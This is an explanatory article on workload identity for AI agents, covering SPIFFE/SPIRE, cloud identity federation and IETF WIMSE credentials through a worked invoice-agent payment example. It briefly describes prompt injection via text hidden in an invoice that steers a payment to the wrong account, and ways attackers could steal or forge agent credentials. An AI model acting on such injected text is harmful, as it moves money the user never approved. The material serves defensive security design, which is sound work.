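# Workload identity for AI agents: SPIFFE, cloud identity federation and IETF WIMSE

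## Workload identity and why it is proposed for AI agents

Workload identity is the practice of giving a running program its own name and a short-lived cryptographic credential that proves the name. A workload is a running instance of software that does a particular job, such as a web server or a nightly backup. Programs in a data centre call one another all day with nobody present to type a password, so the receiving program needs another way to establish which program sent each request. The main systems for this are SPIFFE, workload identity federation and the WIMSE specifications. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming workloads and proving the names. In workload identity federation, a service such as a cloud platform accepts another system's workload token and returns its own short-lived access token. WIMSE is a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes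 many of the internet's technical standards. Engineers built these systems for ordinary cloud software, and some now propose them for AI agents, which are programs that repeatedly query a language model and call tools until a task ends.

Suppose the accounts department at a company, example.com, runs an invoice agent. Ana, an employee, asks it to pay this month's suppliers. The invoice agent starts a second AI agent, called a sub-agent, to read the invoices and pull out the amounts. The invoice agent then sends requests to a payments tool, a separate service that moves the money. The payments tool should identify the caller before acting on any request.

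### The first secret

The traditional answer is a password or an API key, a long random string that the operator of the payments tool issues and the invoice agent sends with every request. Somebody has to put that string where the agent can read it, usually in a configuration file or an environment variable (a named value that a program receives when it starts), and anyone else who can read the same place can copy it. *Workload Identity Practices*, a WIMSE draft (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026), adds that people must provision and rotate the secret, or build automation that does, and that anyone who steals it can impersonate the workload.

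Moving the key into a vault, a server that guards secrets and hands them out on request, helps less than one might hope, because the vault also has to establish who is asking. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026), an article on the project's blog, follows one such chain down. The database password sits in a vault, a token unlocks the vault, a build system delivers the token, and the build system logs in with a password. The article calls the credential at the end of the chain "secret zero". It tends to be long-lived, since people are afraid to change it, and it works for anything that can read the file. (The turtle comes from the old joke about the world resting on turtles all the way down, which the project's book, SPIFFE's *Solving the bottom turtle*, retells.)

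Workload identity avoids this chain of credentials by identifying a program from what other software can observe about it, rather than from something it held when it started. The operating system records which user account a process runs under. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, records what it started and where. A trusted component on the machine can look up those facts and issue a credential to the process that matches them. The process doesn't log in to get this credential, so, as Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho point out, it doesn't need one credential to obtain another. This shifts the trust to the platform and whoever configures it.

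### Keys, certificates and tokens

These credentials depend on public-key cryptography. A program generates a linked pair of keys, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it can give to anyone. It signs a message by using the private key to compute a value that only the holder of that key could produce. Anyone with the public key can check the signature. Signing a fresh message therefore shows control of the private key without revealing it, which engineers call proof of possession.

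A public key doesn't include its owner's name, so a certificate puts the two together in a small file. A certificate authority, whose own public key the recipients already trust, signs the file. When a browser opens a bank's website, the site presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. This exchange is part of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The browser normally presents no certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides present one and prove that they hold the matching key. If the invoice agent connected to the payments tool over mutual TLS, the tool would have an authenticated name for the agent before the first request arrived.

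A JSON Web Token, or JWT, is another way to carry a workload's name. It is a short text of labelled statements, called claims, signed by the issuer, and a program can attach it to a single request. A draft by Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho shows a sample SPIFFE token with four claims: the workload's name (spiffe://example.org/myservice), the one service that should accept the token, the time of issue, and an expiry 300 seconds later. The format does not require such a short lifetime, and the same draft's sample Kubernetes token expires a year after issue.

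An attacker who alters a JWT will fail the signature check, but one who copies it unchanged will pass. A credential that works for anyone who holds it is called a bearer token. API keys are also bearer tokens, but they usually don't expire. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) reduces the risk from a stolen token by binding it to a key. The token contains the workload's public key, and the sender must also prove that it holds the matching private key. A token found in a log file is then useless on its own, but binding does little to stop an attacker who has broken into the process and can make it sign.

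Programs often access outside services through OAuth, a framework in which an authorization server decides whether to grant access and issues an access token to the requesting program. Ana could log in at the authorization server and approve the invoice agent's access to payments. The payments tool would then check the resulting token without receiving Ana's password. OAuth alone does not remove the first secret, because a workload acting with no user present has traditionally obtained its access token by sending the authorization server a static client secret, which is stored in a file like any other secret.

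Identification, authentication and authorization are easy to confuse. A request that contains the name "invoice agent" identifies its sender, but any program could have written that name. Authentication checks that the sender really controls the name. Authorization then determines whether that sender may do a particular thing. In the architecture of Salowey and colleagues, a workload that receives a request authenticates the caller, uses the result to determine which of its functions that caller may use, and rejects anything else. SPIFFE covers only identification and authentication. Its original design document, *Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone* (Beda, 2016), explicitly puts authorization out of scope and leaves it to each program. A valid credential for the invoice agent therefore does not determine whether the agent should be able to send a large sum to a supplier nobody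 at example.com has dealt with before.

### From cloud services to AI agents

Google had rolled out an internal system called LOAS by about 2005, according to *Intro*, a conference talk on SPIFFE's history (Jessup and Feldman, 2018). Joe Beda proposed SPIFFE in 2016. By then, scheduling software was automatically placing programs on machines and moving them between machines, and companies were controlling traffic with network rules about which endpoint could reach which. Beda objected that such rules, used alone, treat any program that can reach a service as permitted to use it. He proposed that a trusted component on each machine give the workloads there certificates lasting an hour or two. An intruder who took over one machine would then get only the identities of the workloads assigned to it. SPIFFE and its reference software, SPIRE, were first released in 2017, and the Cloud Native Computing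 Foundation, which hosts open-source cloud projects, accepted them in April 2018.

The IETF announced the WIMSE group on 7 March 2024. According to its charter, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, the group was formed because people had been combining OAuth, JWTs and SPIFFE in various ways and in relative isolation, which led to inconsistencies and possible security holes.

WIMSE began working on AI agents with *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by six people who work at OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Okta and three other companies. The draft argues that many people are inventing identity schemes for AI agents without noticing that suitable standards exist. It describes a model for combining those standards, called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). WIMSE adopted the draft and, by 9 September 2026,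 had replaced it with a group document named after AIMS. That document is still a working draft, which the group can change or abandon.

The argument for reuse depends on how Kasselman and colleagues define an AI agent. They define it as a workload that goes back and forth between a large language model and a set of tools until either the model or the program's own logic ends the task. Not everyone accepts that this definition fits every AI agent. When Ana makes a request, the invoice agent's program sends the model a body of text, called the context, that contains her request, descriptions of the available tools and any earlier results. The model returns output that selects a tool, such as the payments tool with an amount and an account number. The program makes that call, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. When the task is complete, the program may report back to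 Ana.

In this loop, only the program can hold the invoice agent's private key and sign with it. The model takes in text and returns text, often on another company's hardware, and under the draft it is another service to which the AI agent must authenticate. The draft also bars the model from any access to credentials because of prompt injection, in which text in an AI agent's input makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. A sentence hidden in a supplier's invoice cannot make the model reveal a key that was never in its context. It may still lead the model to select a payment to the wrong account, and the program would then send that request under a valid credential with the correct name on it, even though Ana never wanted the payment.

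The word "agent" is confusing here because it was already used in workload identity for something else. SPIRE consists of a server and a background program, or daemon, called the SPIRE agent, which runs on each machine, inspects local processes and supplies them with credentials. Salowey and colleagues also use "agent" for the component that provisions credentials. Neither component involves a language model. At example.com, the SPIRE node agent would be the software that gives the invoice agent its credential.

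### What AI agents and tools use now

Most available figures concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting language-model applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and a client inside the AI application calls them. The payments tool could be an MCP server.

The most quoted survey is *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), which the security company Astrix published on 15 October 2025. Astrix found 5,205 distinct GitHub repositories and had a language model classify the credentials described in each one's README file (the page that tells a user how to install the software). About 88% of servers needed credentials. About 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens (keys that a user generates from an account), and 8.5% used OAuth. Of the API keys, 79% reached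 the server through environment variables.

Those percentages are uncertain. The classifier could not identify the credential type for another 26.4% of servers, so the true static share could be well above 53%, and the OAuth share could be higher too. About 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the percentages probably describe about 3,700 servers, not 5,205. The search also favoured popular repositories, and Astrix sells products for managing this kind of credential. The broad finding is still plausible. The first sample servers for GitHub and GitLab took personal access tokens, the one for the Postgres database took a username and password, and thousands of developers copied the pattern. MCP had no authorization rules at launch. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) dates the first OAuth-based framework to March 2025,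 with three further revisions by July 2026, so many early servers follow assumptions that the specification has since dropped.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published a newer and larger count in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each one MCP's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication, 29.00% required a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 of a company's internal customer records to any caller.

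The 8.5% and 30.45% figures measure different things, so they don't show that OAuth use has more than tripled. Skverer studied published source code, mainly to see what credential an MCP server uses to reach the service behind it, as when the payments tool logs in to a bank. Zhou and colleagues studied live servers on the public internet to see what a client must present to the MCP server, as when the invoice agent calls the payments tool. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) also looked at the client's side, and found in July 2026 that 91.8% of 414 live servers lacked OAuth. That sample is small, and the tests simulated an outsider without credentials, which probably favours servers that let outsiders in. OAuth also doesn't guarantee a sound check. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers closely and found at least one flaw in every one. None of the three studies has a category for workload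 certificates or SPIFFE credentials, and they largely leave out company-internal servers, where one would most expect to find them.

Static keys do leak. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them still valid. Astrix offers a free wrapper that fetches the key from a vault and places it in the MCP server's environment at start-up. This keeps the key out of configuration files, but the wrapper still needs a first secret to authenticate to the vault.

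Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for AI agents, partly because, they say, the keys convey no identity. That claim is a little strong, since an operator can issue a separate key to each client and keep a list of who received which key. But the list doesn't show who is sending a key now. Suppose the payments tool accepts a key that the invoice agent keeps in an environment variable. If the invoice agent starts the sub-agent as a child process in the usual way, the sub-agent inherits the variable and can send the key too. So can a script that Ana runs on the same account, or a stranger who found the key in a public repository. The payments tool's log would show the same key each time. A workload credential bound to a private key would shut out the stranger. Whether it would also distinguish the sub-agent from the invoice agent, or show that Ana had asked for the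 payment, depends on which name the credential contains and what the issuer checked before issuing it.

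## How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue an identity to a running process

In SPIRE, a registration entry specifies the name in a credential and the checks required before it is issued. Somebody at example.com has to create this short record before the invoice agent can obtain an identity. The SPIRE server stores these entries and signs the credentials that the node agents deliver.

### The name and the registration entry

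The name is a SPIFFE ID, a URI made of a trust domain and a path. A trust domain is the set of workloads whose identities come from one authority, in this case example.com's SPIRE server. Administrators choose the path and decide what it means, and even a random string is valid. On Kubernetes, they often build it from a program's namespace (a named division of the cluster) and service account (an account for software instead of a person), both of which the cluster already records. If the invoice agent runs in the finance namespace under the invoice-agent service account, its SPIFFE ID could be spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent.

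Adapted from a sample in SPIFFE's Kubernetes tutorial, the invoice agent's registration entry might look like this:

```
SPIFFE ID      : spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent
Parent ID      : spiffe://example.com/ns/spire/sa/spire-agent
X509-SVID TTL  : default
JWT-SVID TTL   : default
Selector       : k8s:ns:finance
Selector       : k8s:sa:invoice-agent
```

The selectors are properties of a process that the node agent can observe, and a process must have all of them to get the name. The parent ID determines which node agents receive the entry. The TTL ("time to live") is the lifetime of the credentials.

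Nothing requires a SPIFFE ID to match the selectors. A sample command in SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* creates an ID ending in ns/default/sa/default but lists only the namespace as a selector. The command ends with a stray backslash, so a line may be missing. As written, it would make every pod in that namespace eligible for the ID, whatever the pod's service account. (A pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit under a single service account.) An administrator who saw that ID in a log would probably assume that the caller ran under the default service account, but it could have run under another.

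### Attesting the machine

Attestation means checking facts about a machine or process before giving it an identity. SPIRE attests the machine first. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes this process on AWS, which provides an identity document for each virtual machine. The node agent sends that document to the SPIRE server, which validates it by calling AWS, looks up further facts such as the machine's tags, and signs a credential for the node agent itself. This credential is an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), the same kind of short-lived document that the invoice agent will receive later. On Kubernetes, the node agent can instead present a service account token from the cluster. On a machine with a security chip, it can prove that it controls a key stored in the chip.

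If no platform can confirm a machine's identity, the operator can generate a join token on the server and copy it to the machine, where the node agent presents it once. An unused token expires after ten minutes by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. The token is a big improvement on a password in a file, but it is still a secret that somebody has to deliver. SPIRE removes the need for an initial secret only where something else can already identify the machine.

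The node agent also has to authenticate the server, so it needs a starting copy of the trust bundle, the set of public keys and certificates used to verify the trust domain's signatures. This copy has to be genuine, though it doesn't need to be secret. SPIRE has a setting for testing that lets the agent skip authenticating the server. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* warns that an attacker between the node agent and the server could then control the SPIRE infrastructure.

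Once it has its own SVID, the node agent connects to the server over mutual TLS and downloads the registration entries it is entitled to. These are the entries that name it as parent, those that apply to a group of machines it belongs to, and any entries beneath them. For each entry, the node agent generates a key pair and sends the server a certificate signing request containing the public key. The server returns a signed X.509 certificate. This can happen before the invoice agent starts, so its certificate is usually ready by then.

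The parent ID in the sample entry covers every node agent in the cluster. ADMIN Magazine's SPIRE tutorial, which uses the same set-up, explains that each node agent then receives the SVIDs of all the workloads registered under that parent. If example.com registered the payments tool this way, every machine in the cluster would hold a valid key and certificate for the tool, including machines where it never runs. An intruder on one machine could take all of these identities, which defeats the limit that Beda had in mind. An operator can register workloads against smaller groups of machines, but Kubernetes then has fewer machines on which to run each workload.

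### A request with no credential

When the invoice agent starts, it reads an environment variable to find the address of the Workload API, the local service through which SPIRE delivers credentials. The address usually points to a Unix domain socket, a connection point that appears as a file on the machine. This address is not secret, unlike the API key that a sub-agent could inherit and use anywhere.

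The invoice agent opens the socket and requests an SVID without sending a password, key or name. SPIFFE's standard for this endpoint forbids requiring clients to authenticate, since a newly started workload has nothing to authenticate with. Every request includes a fixed header to defend against server-side request forgery, in which an outsider tricks a program into sending a request for them. This is a realistic risk for an AI agent with a tool that fetches whatever web address the model selects. But the header is public, so it doesn't stop code that can write its own requests.

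The node agent identifies the caller by looking it up instead of requiring a login. The kernel, the core of the operating system, supplies the process ID of the program at the other end of the socket. The node agent passes that ID to plugins called workload attestors. The Unix attestor looks up details such as the user account under which the process runs. The Kubernetes attestor queries the kubelet, the program that manages pods on each machine, to find the caller's namespace and service account. Because this method depends on local observation, the node agent and the workload must run on the same machine, as Segat (2026) points out in *Federating Trust Perimeters*.

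The attestors return their findings as selectors. For the invoice agent, these would include k8s:ns:finance and k8s:sa:invoice-agent, along with others that the entry doesn't mention. The extra selectors don't prevent a match, because the node agent looks for entries whose selectors all appear among the findings. It finds the invoice agent's entry and sends back the certificate, the matching private key and the trust bundle. SPIFFE's Workload API standard requires the private key to be sent over the socket unencrypted.

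A caller that matches several entries receives a separate SVID for each name, so an overly broad entry can give a program an unintended extra identity. If a caller matches no entry, it gets a "permission denied" error and may retry later in case its registration is still propagating.

Both selectors in the sample entry describe the pod, so any process inside the pod satisfies them. Suppose the invoice agent has a tool that runs model-written code in the same pod, with access to the socket. That code can call the Workload API and receive a private key and a certificate in the invoice agent's name. Kasselman and colleagues want to keep credentials away from the model, but an operator with this setup could break that rule without putting a key in the model's context. Running the code in a separate pod, under another service account, would fix this. Adding a selector for the Unix user account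 would also help if the code runs under a different account from the agent's.

A sub-agent in the same pod would also get the invoice agent's name. None of these selectors covers the model, its instructions or the employee who made the request. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity* that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content", which fairly describes what the node agent has checked.

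### Three kinds of SVID

SPIFFE defines three SVID formats. All three contain a SPIFFE ID and a signature from the trust domain, but they differ in what a thief can do with a copy.

| | X509-SVID | JWT-SVID | WIT-SVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | X.509 certificate | Signed token | Signed token |
| Main contents | SPIFFE ID, workload's public key, expiry | SPIFFE ID, intended recipient, expiry | SPIFFE ID, workload's public key, expiry |
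| What the recipient checks | Signatures back to the trust bundle; proof of the private key during the TLS handshake | Signature, recipient and expiry | Signature and expiry; a separate proof made with the private key |
| Stolen copy without a private key | Useless | Works at the intended recipient until it expires | Useless |
| Stolen copy with its private key | Works until it expires | Has no private key | Works until it expires |

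The invoice agent would use an X509-SVID to open a mutual TLS connection to the payments tool. SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* specification allows exactly one SPIFFE ID per certificate, since more than one would complicate auditing and authorization. The payments tool must check that the certificate is a workload certificate, not one of the authority's signing certificates, which are never valid for authentication.

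An X509-SVID authenticates a connection, but a request may cross more than one connection to reach a service. Many companies put a load balancer in front of a service to spread requests over several copies of it. If the load balancer ends the invoice agent's TLS connection and opens its own to the payments tool, the tool receives the load balancer's certificate instead of the agent's. A JWT-SVID can still identify the agent because it travels inside the request. The invoice agent requests this token from the Workload API and specifies the audience, meaning the service that should accept it.

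A JWT-SVID is a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it. Its audience and expiry limit the damage from a theft but don't prevent the theft. SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* specification strongly recommends a single audience for each token. If the invoice agent obtained one token for both the payments tool and an email tool, the email tool could present that token to the payments tool and impersonate the invoice agent. Recipients don't have to track tokens they have already seen, so a thief may be able to use the same one repeatedly.

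The WIT-SVID is SPIFFE's version of the Workload Identity Token from the WIMSE group. It travels with a single request, as a JWT-SVID does, but requires proof of possession. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* bans the token from the HTTP header where bearer tokens normally go, because a service that expected an ordinary JWT there might accept it without asking for the proof. The audience is specified in the proof rather than in the token.

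For AI agents that call tools through proxies and gateways, the WIT-SVID looks like the best fit of the three formats, but it is the least mature. SPIFFE classes its specification as "incubating", and SPIRE's support for it is experimental and off by default. SPIFFE implementations must support the X.509 and JWT formats, which also work with much existing software, so operators deploying SPIRE for AI agents today would probably use those two.

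### Renewal, expiry and a stolen credential

By default, an X509-SVID from SPIRE lasts one hour and a JWT-SVID lasts five minutes. The node agent renews an X509-SVID when half its lifetime has passed. The invoice agent keeps its connection to the Workload API open and receives a new certificate and key over it about every half hour, without restarting.

SPIFFE relies mostly on expiry rather than revocation to invalidate SVIDs. A traditional certificate authority can publish a list of certificates that recipients should no longer accept. The Workload API has an optional field for such lists, but SPIFFE defines no way to tell recipients that a WIT-SVID has been revoked. According to its core standard, withdrawing any SVID on a live system takes time because the old ones must first expire.

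If an administrator finds that somebody has copied the invoice agent's key and certificate, they can delete the registration entry. The node agent then stops supplying the identity. Under the SPIFFE standard, the workload is also supposed to stop using the SVID it already has, but the thief will ignore that rule. The administrator can also configure the payments tool to refuse the invoice agent's SPIFFE ID, which blocks the thief at once but also blocks the real invoice agent. Registration entries can have an expiry date, which could be used to give an AI agent an identity for one afternoon, but SPIFFE describes this as a data management feature, not a security feature.

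It is easy to work out how long a stolen X509-SVID stays useful. Call its lifetime *T* and suppose that SPIRE renews it at *T*/2. The workload's current certificate is then always between 0 and *T*/2 old. If the theft happens at a random moment, every age in that range is equally likely, and the average age is *T*/4. The average time left is therefore

*T* − *T*/4 = 3*T*/4

With SPIRE's default lifetime of one hour, a stolen credential remains valid for 45 minutes on average, and always for between 30 and 60. A stolen static API key, by comparison, often works until somebody notices the theft. Even so, 45 minutes is long enough for a program to send many payments.

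The calculation assumes that the attacker copies the key once and then loses access. An attacker who stays inside the invoice agent's pod can collect each new key as it arrives or call the Workload API again. The exposure then lasts throughout the break-in and until the last stolen certificate expires.

Early renewal makes a stolen certificate stay valid longer on average. If SPIRE waited until just before expiry, the average time left would fall from 3*T*/4 to *T*/2, or 30 minutes. But renewing at the halfway point helps workloads survive a server outage, because every certificate in use still has at least *T*/2 left when the server fails. Under the defaults, workloads can keep connecting for half an hour. Cutting the lifetime to ten minutes would reduce the average exposure to seven and a half minutes, but a five-minute outage could start to break connections.

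Operators can also configure SPIRE to issue longer-lived certificates. Its "availability target" setting is for companies that want credentials to outlast a long outage. The target must be at least 24 hours, and the certificate's lifetime must exceed it by at least 12 hours, so the shortest lifetime allowed is 36 hours. SPIRE would renew that certificate with 24 hours left, so one stolen at a random moment before renewal would work for 30 more hours on average.

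### What a compromise would expose

The SPIRE server is the most valuable target because anyone who obtains its signing keys can make a valid SVID for any name in the trust domain, without attesting anything. These keys last 24 hours by default. An operator can keep them in a separate key-management service, which makes them hard to copy, but an intruder who controls the server could still use them to sign SVIDs. To recover, example.com would have to replace the keys and get a new trust bundle to every workload.

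An attacker who can write registration entries doesn't need the keys. They can add an entry that gives the payments tool's SPIFFE ID to their own pod, and SPIRE will issue the credential as usual. It may not be obvious who can write these entries. Many Kubernetes clusters create them automatically with *SPIRE Controller Manager* (pkg.go.dev), a program that watches pods and configuration records called ClusterSPIFFEIDs and updates the server to match. Anyone who can edit those records can effectively write registration entries.

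Example.com also has to trust Kubernetes. A developer who can start a pod in the finance namespace under the invoice-agent service account will get the invoice agent's identity, and SPIRE will have followed the entry correctly. A compromised kubelet could report a false namespace or service account for a pod on its machine and so obtain any identity that the local node agent holds. An attacker who took over the cluster's central control software could do wider damage. They could start pods under any service account and, if SPIRE also relied on the cluster's tokens to attest machines, pass off their own machine as one of the company's.

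Compromising the node agent on a single machine exposes the keys for every entry the agent has received, which may be most of the cluster's entries if they share a parent. The agent is also an attractive target because it needs to inspect other workloads. A sample policy in SPIFFE's documentation for OpenShift, a commercial version of Kubernetes, gives the agent access to the machine's processes, network and files. A compromised kernel is just as bad, because it can supply false information about any process and read the agent's memory. Teleport, a company whose software issues SVIDs, warns that even a misconfiguration can let an attacker supply false information about processes and obtain an SVID for an unauthorized workload.

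SPIRE can also let chosen workloads collect SVIDs for others through its Delegated Identity API, which is useful when the node agent can't attest a workload directly. The delegate can supply the other workload's selectors itself, and the node agent will return the matching SVIDs without further checks. According to SPIFFE's documentation, the delegate can then impersonate every workload whose SVID it obtains this way. A company that runs many AI agents inside one hosting program might want to make that program a delegate, but it would then be trusting the program almost as much as the node agent.

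The Broker API, a newer and still experimental interface, is stricter because the requesting broker can only point to a process or a Kubernetes object, and the node agent determines the selectors itself. However, an authorized broker still receives credentials that belong to another workload.

### Scale and speed

Published figures for SPIRE in production are scarce. The programme for SPIFFE's *Community Day 2026*, held on 27 October, included a talk by engineers from Wise, a money-transfer company. According to the talk's summary, SPIRE has run the company's workload identity and mutual TLS for years, but the summary gives no workload counts or response times. Segat writes that one engineer can manage thousands of certificates with a few configuration objects, but this describes the design rather than a measured result.

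According to SPIFFE's documentation, a SPIRE server by default accepts up to 500 requests per second from each IP address to sign X.509 certificates, with a separate limit of 500 for JWTs. It accepts only one attempt per second from each address to attest a machine.

The signing limit might matter when certificates are short-lived and a load balancer hides the node agents' addresses from the server. In a cluster of 200 machines with 500 registration entries under one shared parent, the node agents would hold 100,000 certificates if each kept one for every entry, even if the cluster ran only 500 workloads. One-hour certificates are renewed every 30 minutes, which would require about 56 signatures per second across the cluster. Five-minute certificates would require about 667. Each machine would still be far below its own limit, but if the load balancer hid the agents' addresses, all their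 requests would count against a single limit of 500 per second, and some renewals would fail. Operators can avoid this by passing on the real addresses or by turning off advance signing for entries that few machines need.

Advance signing makes the usual case fast because the node agent can answer from memory without contacting the server. A new registration takes longer because the server reloads its list of entries every five seconds by default, and the node agent synchronizes with the server every five seconds. A new entry can therefore take around ten seconds to reach the machine, and the server still has to sign the certificate. That delay hardly matters for a web server that will run for weeks, but if example.com created a new registration entry for each sub-agent, a sub-agent with one invoice to read could wait longer for its identity than it takes to read the invoice.

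## How WIMSE credentials prove who sent a request

SPIFFE's WIT-SVID can identify the invoice agent even when its request passes through other machines, but the credential needs a separate proof, which WIMSE defines. The WIMSE group's core drafts cover a general format for workload names, two credentials that contain these names, and three ways to authenticate a request with the credentials.

### Names and credentials

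WIMSE workload identifiers have the same structure as SPIFFE IDs, and SPIFFE IDs are valid WIMSE identifiers. A company that doesn't use SPIFFE can use the new wimse scheme and give its agent an identifier such as wimse://example.com/invoice-agent. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) also keeps SPIFFE's rule of one identifier per credential.

The Workload Identity Certificate is an X.509 certificate that is fully compatible with the X509-SVID and is used mainly for mutual TLS. The Workload Identity Token (WIT), on which SPIFFE based the WIT-SVID, always requires proof of possession.

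To check either credential, the payments tool must already have the public keys of example.com's issuer from its own configuration. A JWT often includes its issuer's web address, but if the tool fetched keys from that address, an attacker could set up an issuer, sign a token in the invoice agent's name and direct the tool to the attacker's own keys. The October 2026 version of the credentials draft removed this way of distributing keys. The tool instead reads the trust domain in the workload's name and uses only the keys configured for that domain.

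### What mutual TLS shows behind a proxy

Suppose Ana's request leads the invoice agent to pay a supplier €900. The payments tool is an MCP server at https://payments.example.com/mcp, behind a proxy that decrypts each request and forwards it over a second TLS connection.

As with a load balancer, the tool receives the proxy's certificate and authenticates only the proxy. The name in the certificate would be the same if the request had come from the sub-agent or any other program the proxy lets through.

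The proxy could copy the invoice agent's name into an HTTP header. The tool would then have to trust the proxy to give the right name, and any program able to reach the tool directly could write the same header. Salowey and Rosomakho (2026), in *Workload Authentication Using Mutual TLS*, say that such a header must not override the name in the certificate unless another mechanism protects the header. If the tool needs to identify the original caller, they recommend adding one of WIMSE's two application-layer proofs, which stay with the request when the connection changes.

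Even without a proxy, mutual TLS identifies the right workload only if each side checks the other's name. Every workload at example.com may hold a valid certificate from the same authority. If the invoice agent accepted any of them, a compromised email tool could pose as the payments tool. The mutual TLS draft therefore requires the agent to check that the name in the certificate is appropriate for the server it meant to reach. If the agent connected by host name, it must also check the host name.

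### A token and a proof

Campbell and Schwenkschuster (2026), in *WIMSE Workload Proof Token*, define the simpler of the two proofs. The Workload Proof Token (WPT) is a small JWT that the invoice agent signs with its own private key, normally for a single request. At nine o'clock, the agent might send these two tokens with its payment request, shown here decoded and with simplified times:

```
Workload-Identity-Token    (signed by example.com's issuer)
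  sub : spiffe://example.com/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent
  cnf : the invoice agent's public key and its algorithm
  exp : 10:00
  jti : wit-4471

Authorization: WPT         (signed by the invoice agent)
  aud : https://payments.example.com/mcp
  exp : 09:02
  jti : 9f2c61d0...
  wth : hash of the Workload Identity Token above
```

The WIT's subject (sub) is the workload's name, and its confirmation claim (cnf) contains the key that the sender must prove it holds. The WIT typically lasts for hours, and the agent can present it to many services. Its unique identifier (jti) is optional unless the operator keeps a list of revoked tokens. The WPT lasts for minutes or seconds, and its audience (aud) limits it to one recipient. Its wth claim is a SHA-256 hash of the WIT, which stops anyone from pairing the WPT with a different WIT.

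The proxy passes both tokens on, and the payments tool checks them:

1. It reads the trust domain in the WIT's subject and selects the issuer keys configured for that domain.
2. It checks the WIT's type, signature and expiry, and takes the invoice agent's public key from it.
3. It checks that the request has exactly one Authorization header and that this contains a single WPT.
4. It checks that the WPT uses the algorithm listed with the key, and verifies the WPT's signature with that key.
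5. It compares the WPT's audience with its own address.
6. It rejects a WPT that has expired, and should also reject one that expires unreasonably far in the future.
7. It hashes the WIT and compares the result with wth.
8. It checks that it hasn't seen the WPT's identifier before. The draft recommends this check but doesn't require it.

The tool has to validate the WIT first because the WIT supplies the key for checking the WPT. Otherwise a forger could write a WIT containing their own public key and produce a valid matching WPT.

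These checks authenticate the invoice agent through the proxy, but they cover little of the request. The WPT protects the address and the tokens, but not the HTTP method, the query or the body. MCP servers usually receive all their tool calls at one address, with the tool's name and arguments in the body. A compromised proxy could therefore change €900 to €90,000, or turn a balance check into a payment, and all eight checks would pass. Campbell and Schwenkschuster acknowledge that the WPT doesn't protect against "an actively malicious middle box". Example.com could add a hash of the body as an extra claim, but recipients ignore claims they don't recognize, so this would work only if the payments tool was programmed to check it.

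People working on AI agents have noticed a similar gap in OAuth. On 1 September 2026, Sangam Das started a thread on the IETF's WIMSE mailing list about binding OAuth-authorized calls to specific tool-call arguments.

In August 2026, the draft moved the WPT into the Authorization header, which created another difficulty for AI agents. OAuth access tokens normally go in that header, and HTTP allows only one set of credentials there. In the March version, Campbell and Schwenkschuster had given the WPT its own header and shown it next to an OAuth access token, with a claim that tied the two together. They made the change on purpose, because if the tool also accepted a bearer token as proof of who was calling, a thief could use a stolen bearer token without the WPT.

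But an access token can also show that Ana approved the payment. Under the new version, tokens about the user must go in separate headers, as transaction tokens already do, and further hashes in the WPT tie them to the proof. An MCP server that expects an OAuth access token in the usual header can't receive a WPT in the same request.

### Signing the request itself

HTTP Message Signatures, an existing IETF standard, can protect the parts of a request that the WPT leaves exposed. Salowey and Sheffer (2026), in *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures*, adapt it for use with the WIT. The invoice agent signs selected parts of the request and sends a list of those parts along with the signature. For the €900 payment, the list might look like this:

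```
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@path" "@query"
    "workload-identity-token" "content-type" "content-digest")
  created=09:00
  expires=09:02
  nonce="k41xTz90..."
  tag="wimse-workload-to-workload"
  wimse-aud="https://payments.example.com/mcp"
  wimse-sign-response
```

The content digest is a hash of the request body, and the payments tool must recompute it. If the proxy changes the amount, the body no longer matches the digest. If the proxy also replaces the digest, the signature check fails. The agent signs the query even when it is empty, so the proxy can't add one. The signature doesn't cover the host name because proxies often rewrite it, so the wimse-aud parameter identifies the intended recipient instead.

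As with the WPT, the tool first validates the WIT. It then finds the signature with the WIMSE tag, verifies it with the key from the WIT, and checks the digest, the audience and the expiry time. It should also reject a nonce (a random value used once) that it has already received.

An incomplete list is dangerous because the signature is still valid but doesn't cover the missing parts. If the invoice agent's software left the content digest off the list, the proxy could change the supplier's account number and replace the digest to match, and the signature would still verify. The tool therefore has to check both the signature and that the list includes every required part.

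Other headers may stay unsigned even when the agent follows the draft exactly. Some payment services use the Idempotency-Key header to recognize a repeated instruction and avoid paying twice. A proxy could change or delete that header undetected unless the agent signs it and the tool requires it to be signed.

The April version of the draft, by Salowey and Sheffer, requires the sender to sign the Authorization header if it is present. The same signature can therefore cover the payment and an OAuth access token sent in its usual place. This looks like the better of the two methods for a payments tool that uses OAuth behind a proxy. The WPT is easier to implement because a program that handles WITs can already process JWTs. Developers can also adapt the WPT to message queues and other systems that don't use HTTP.

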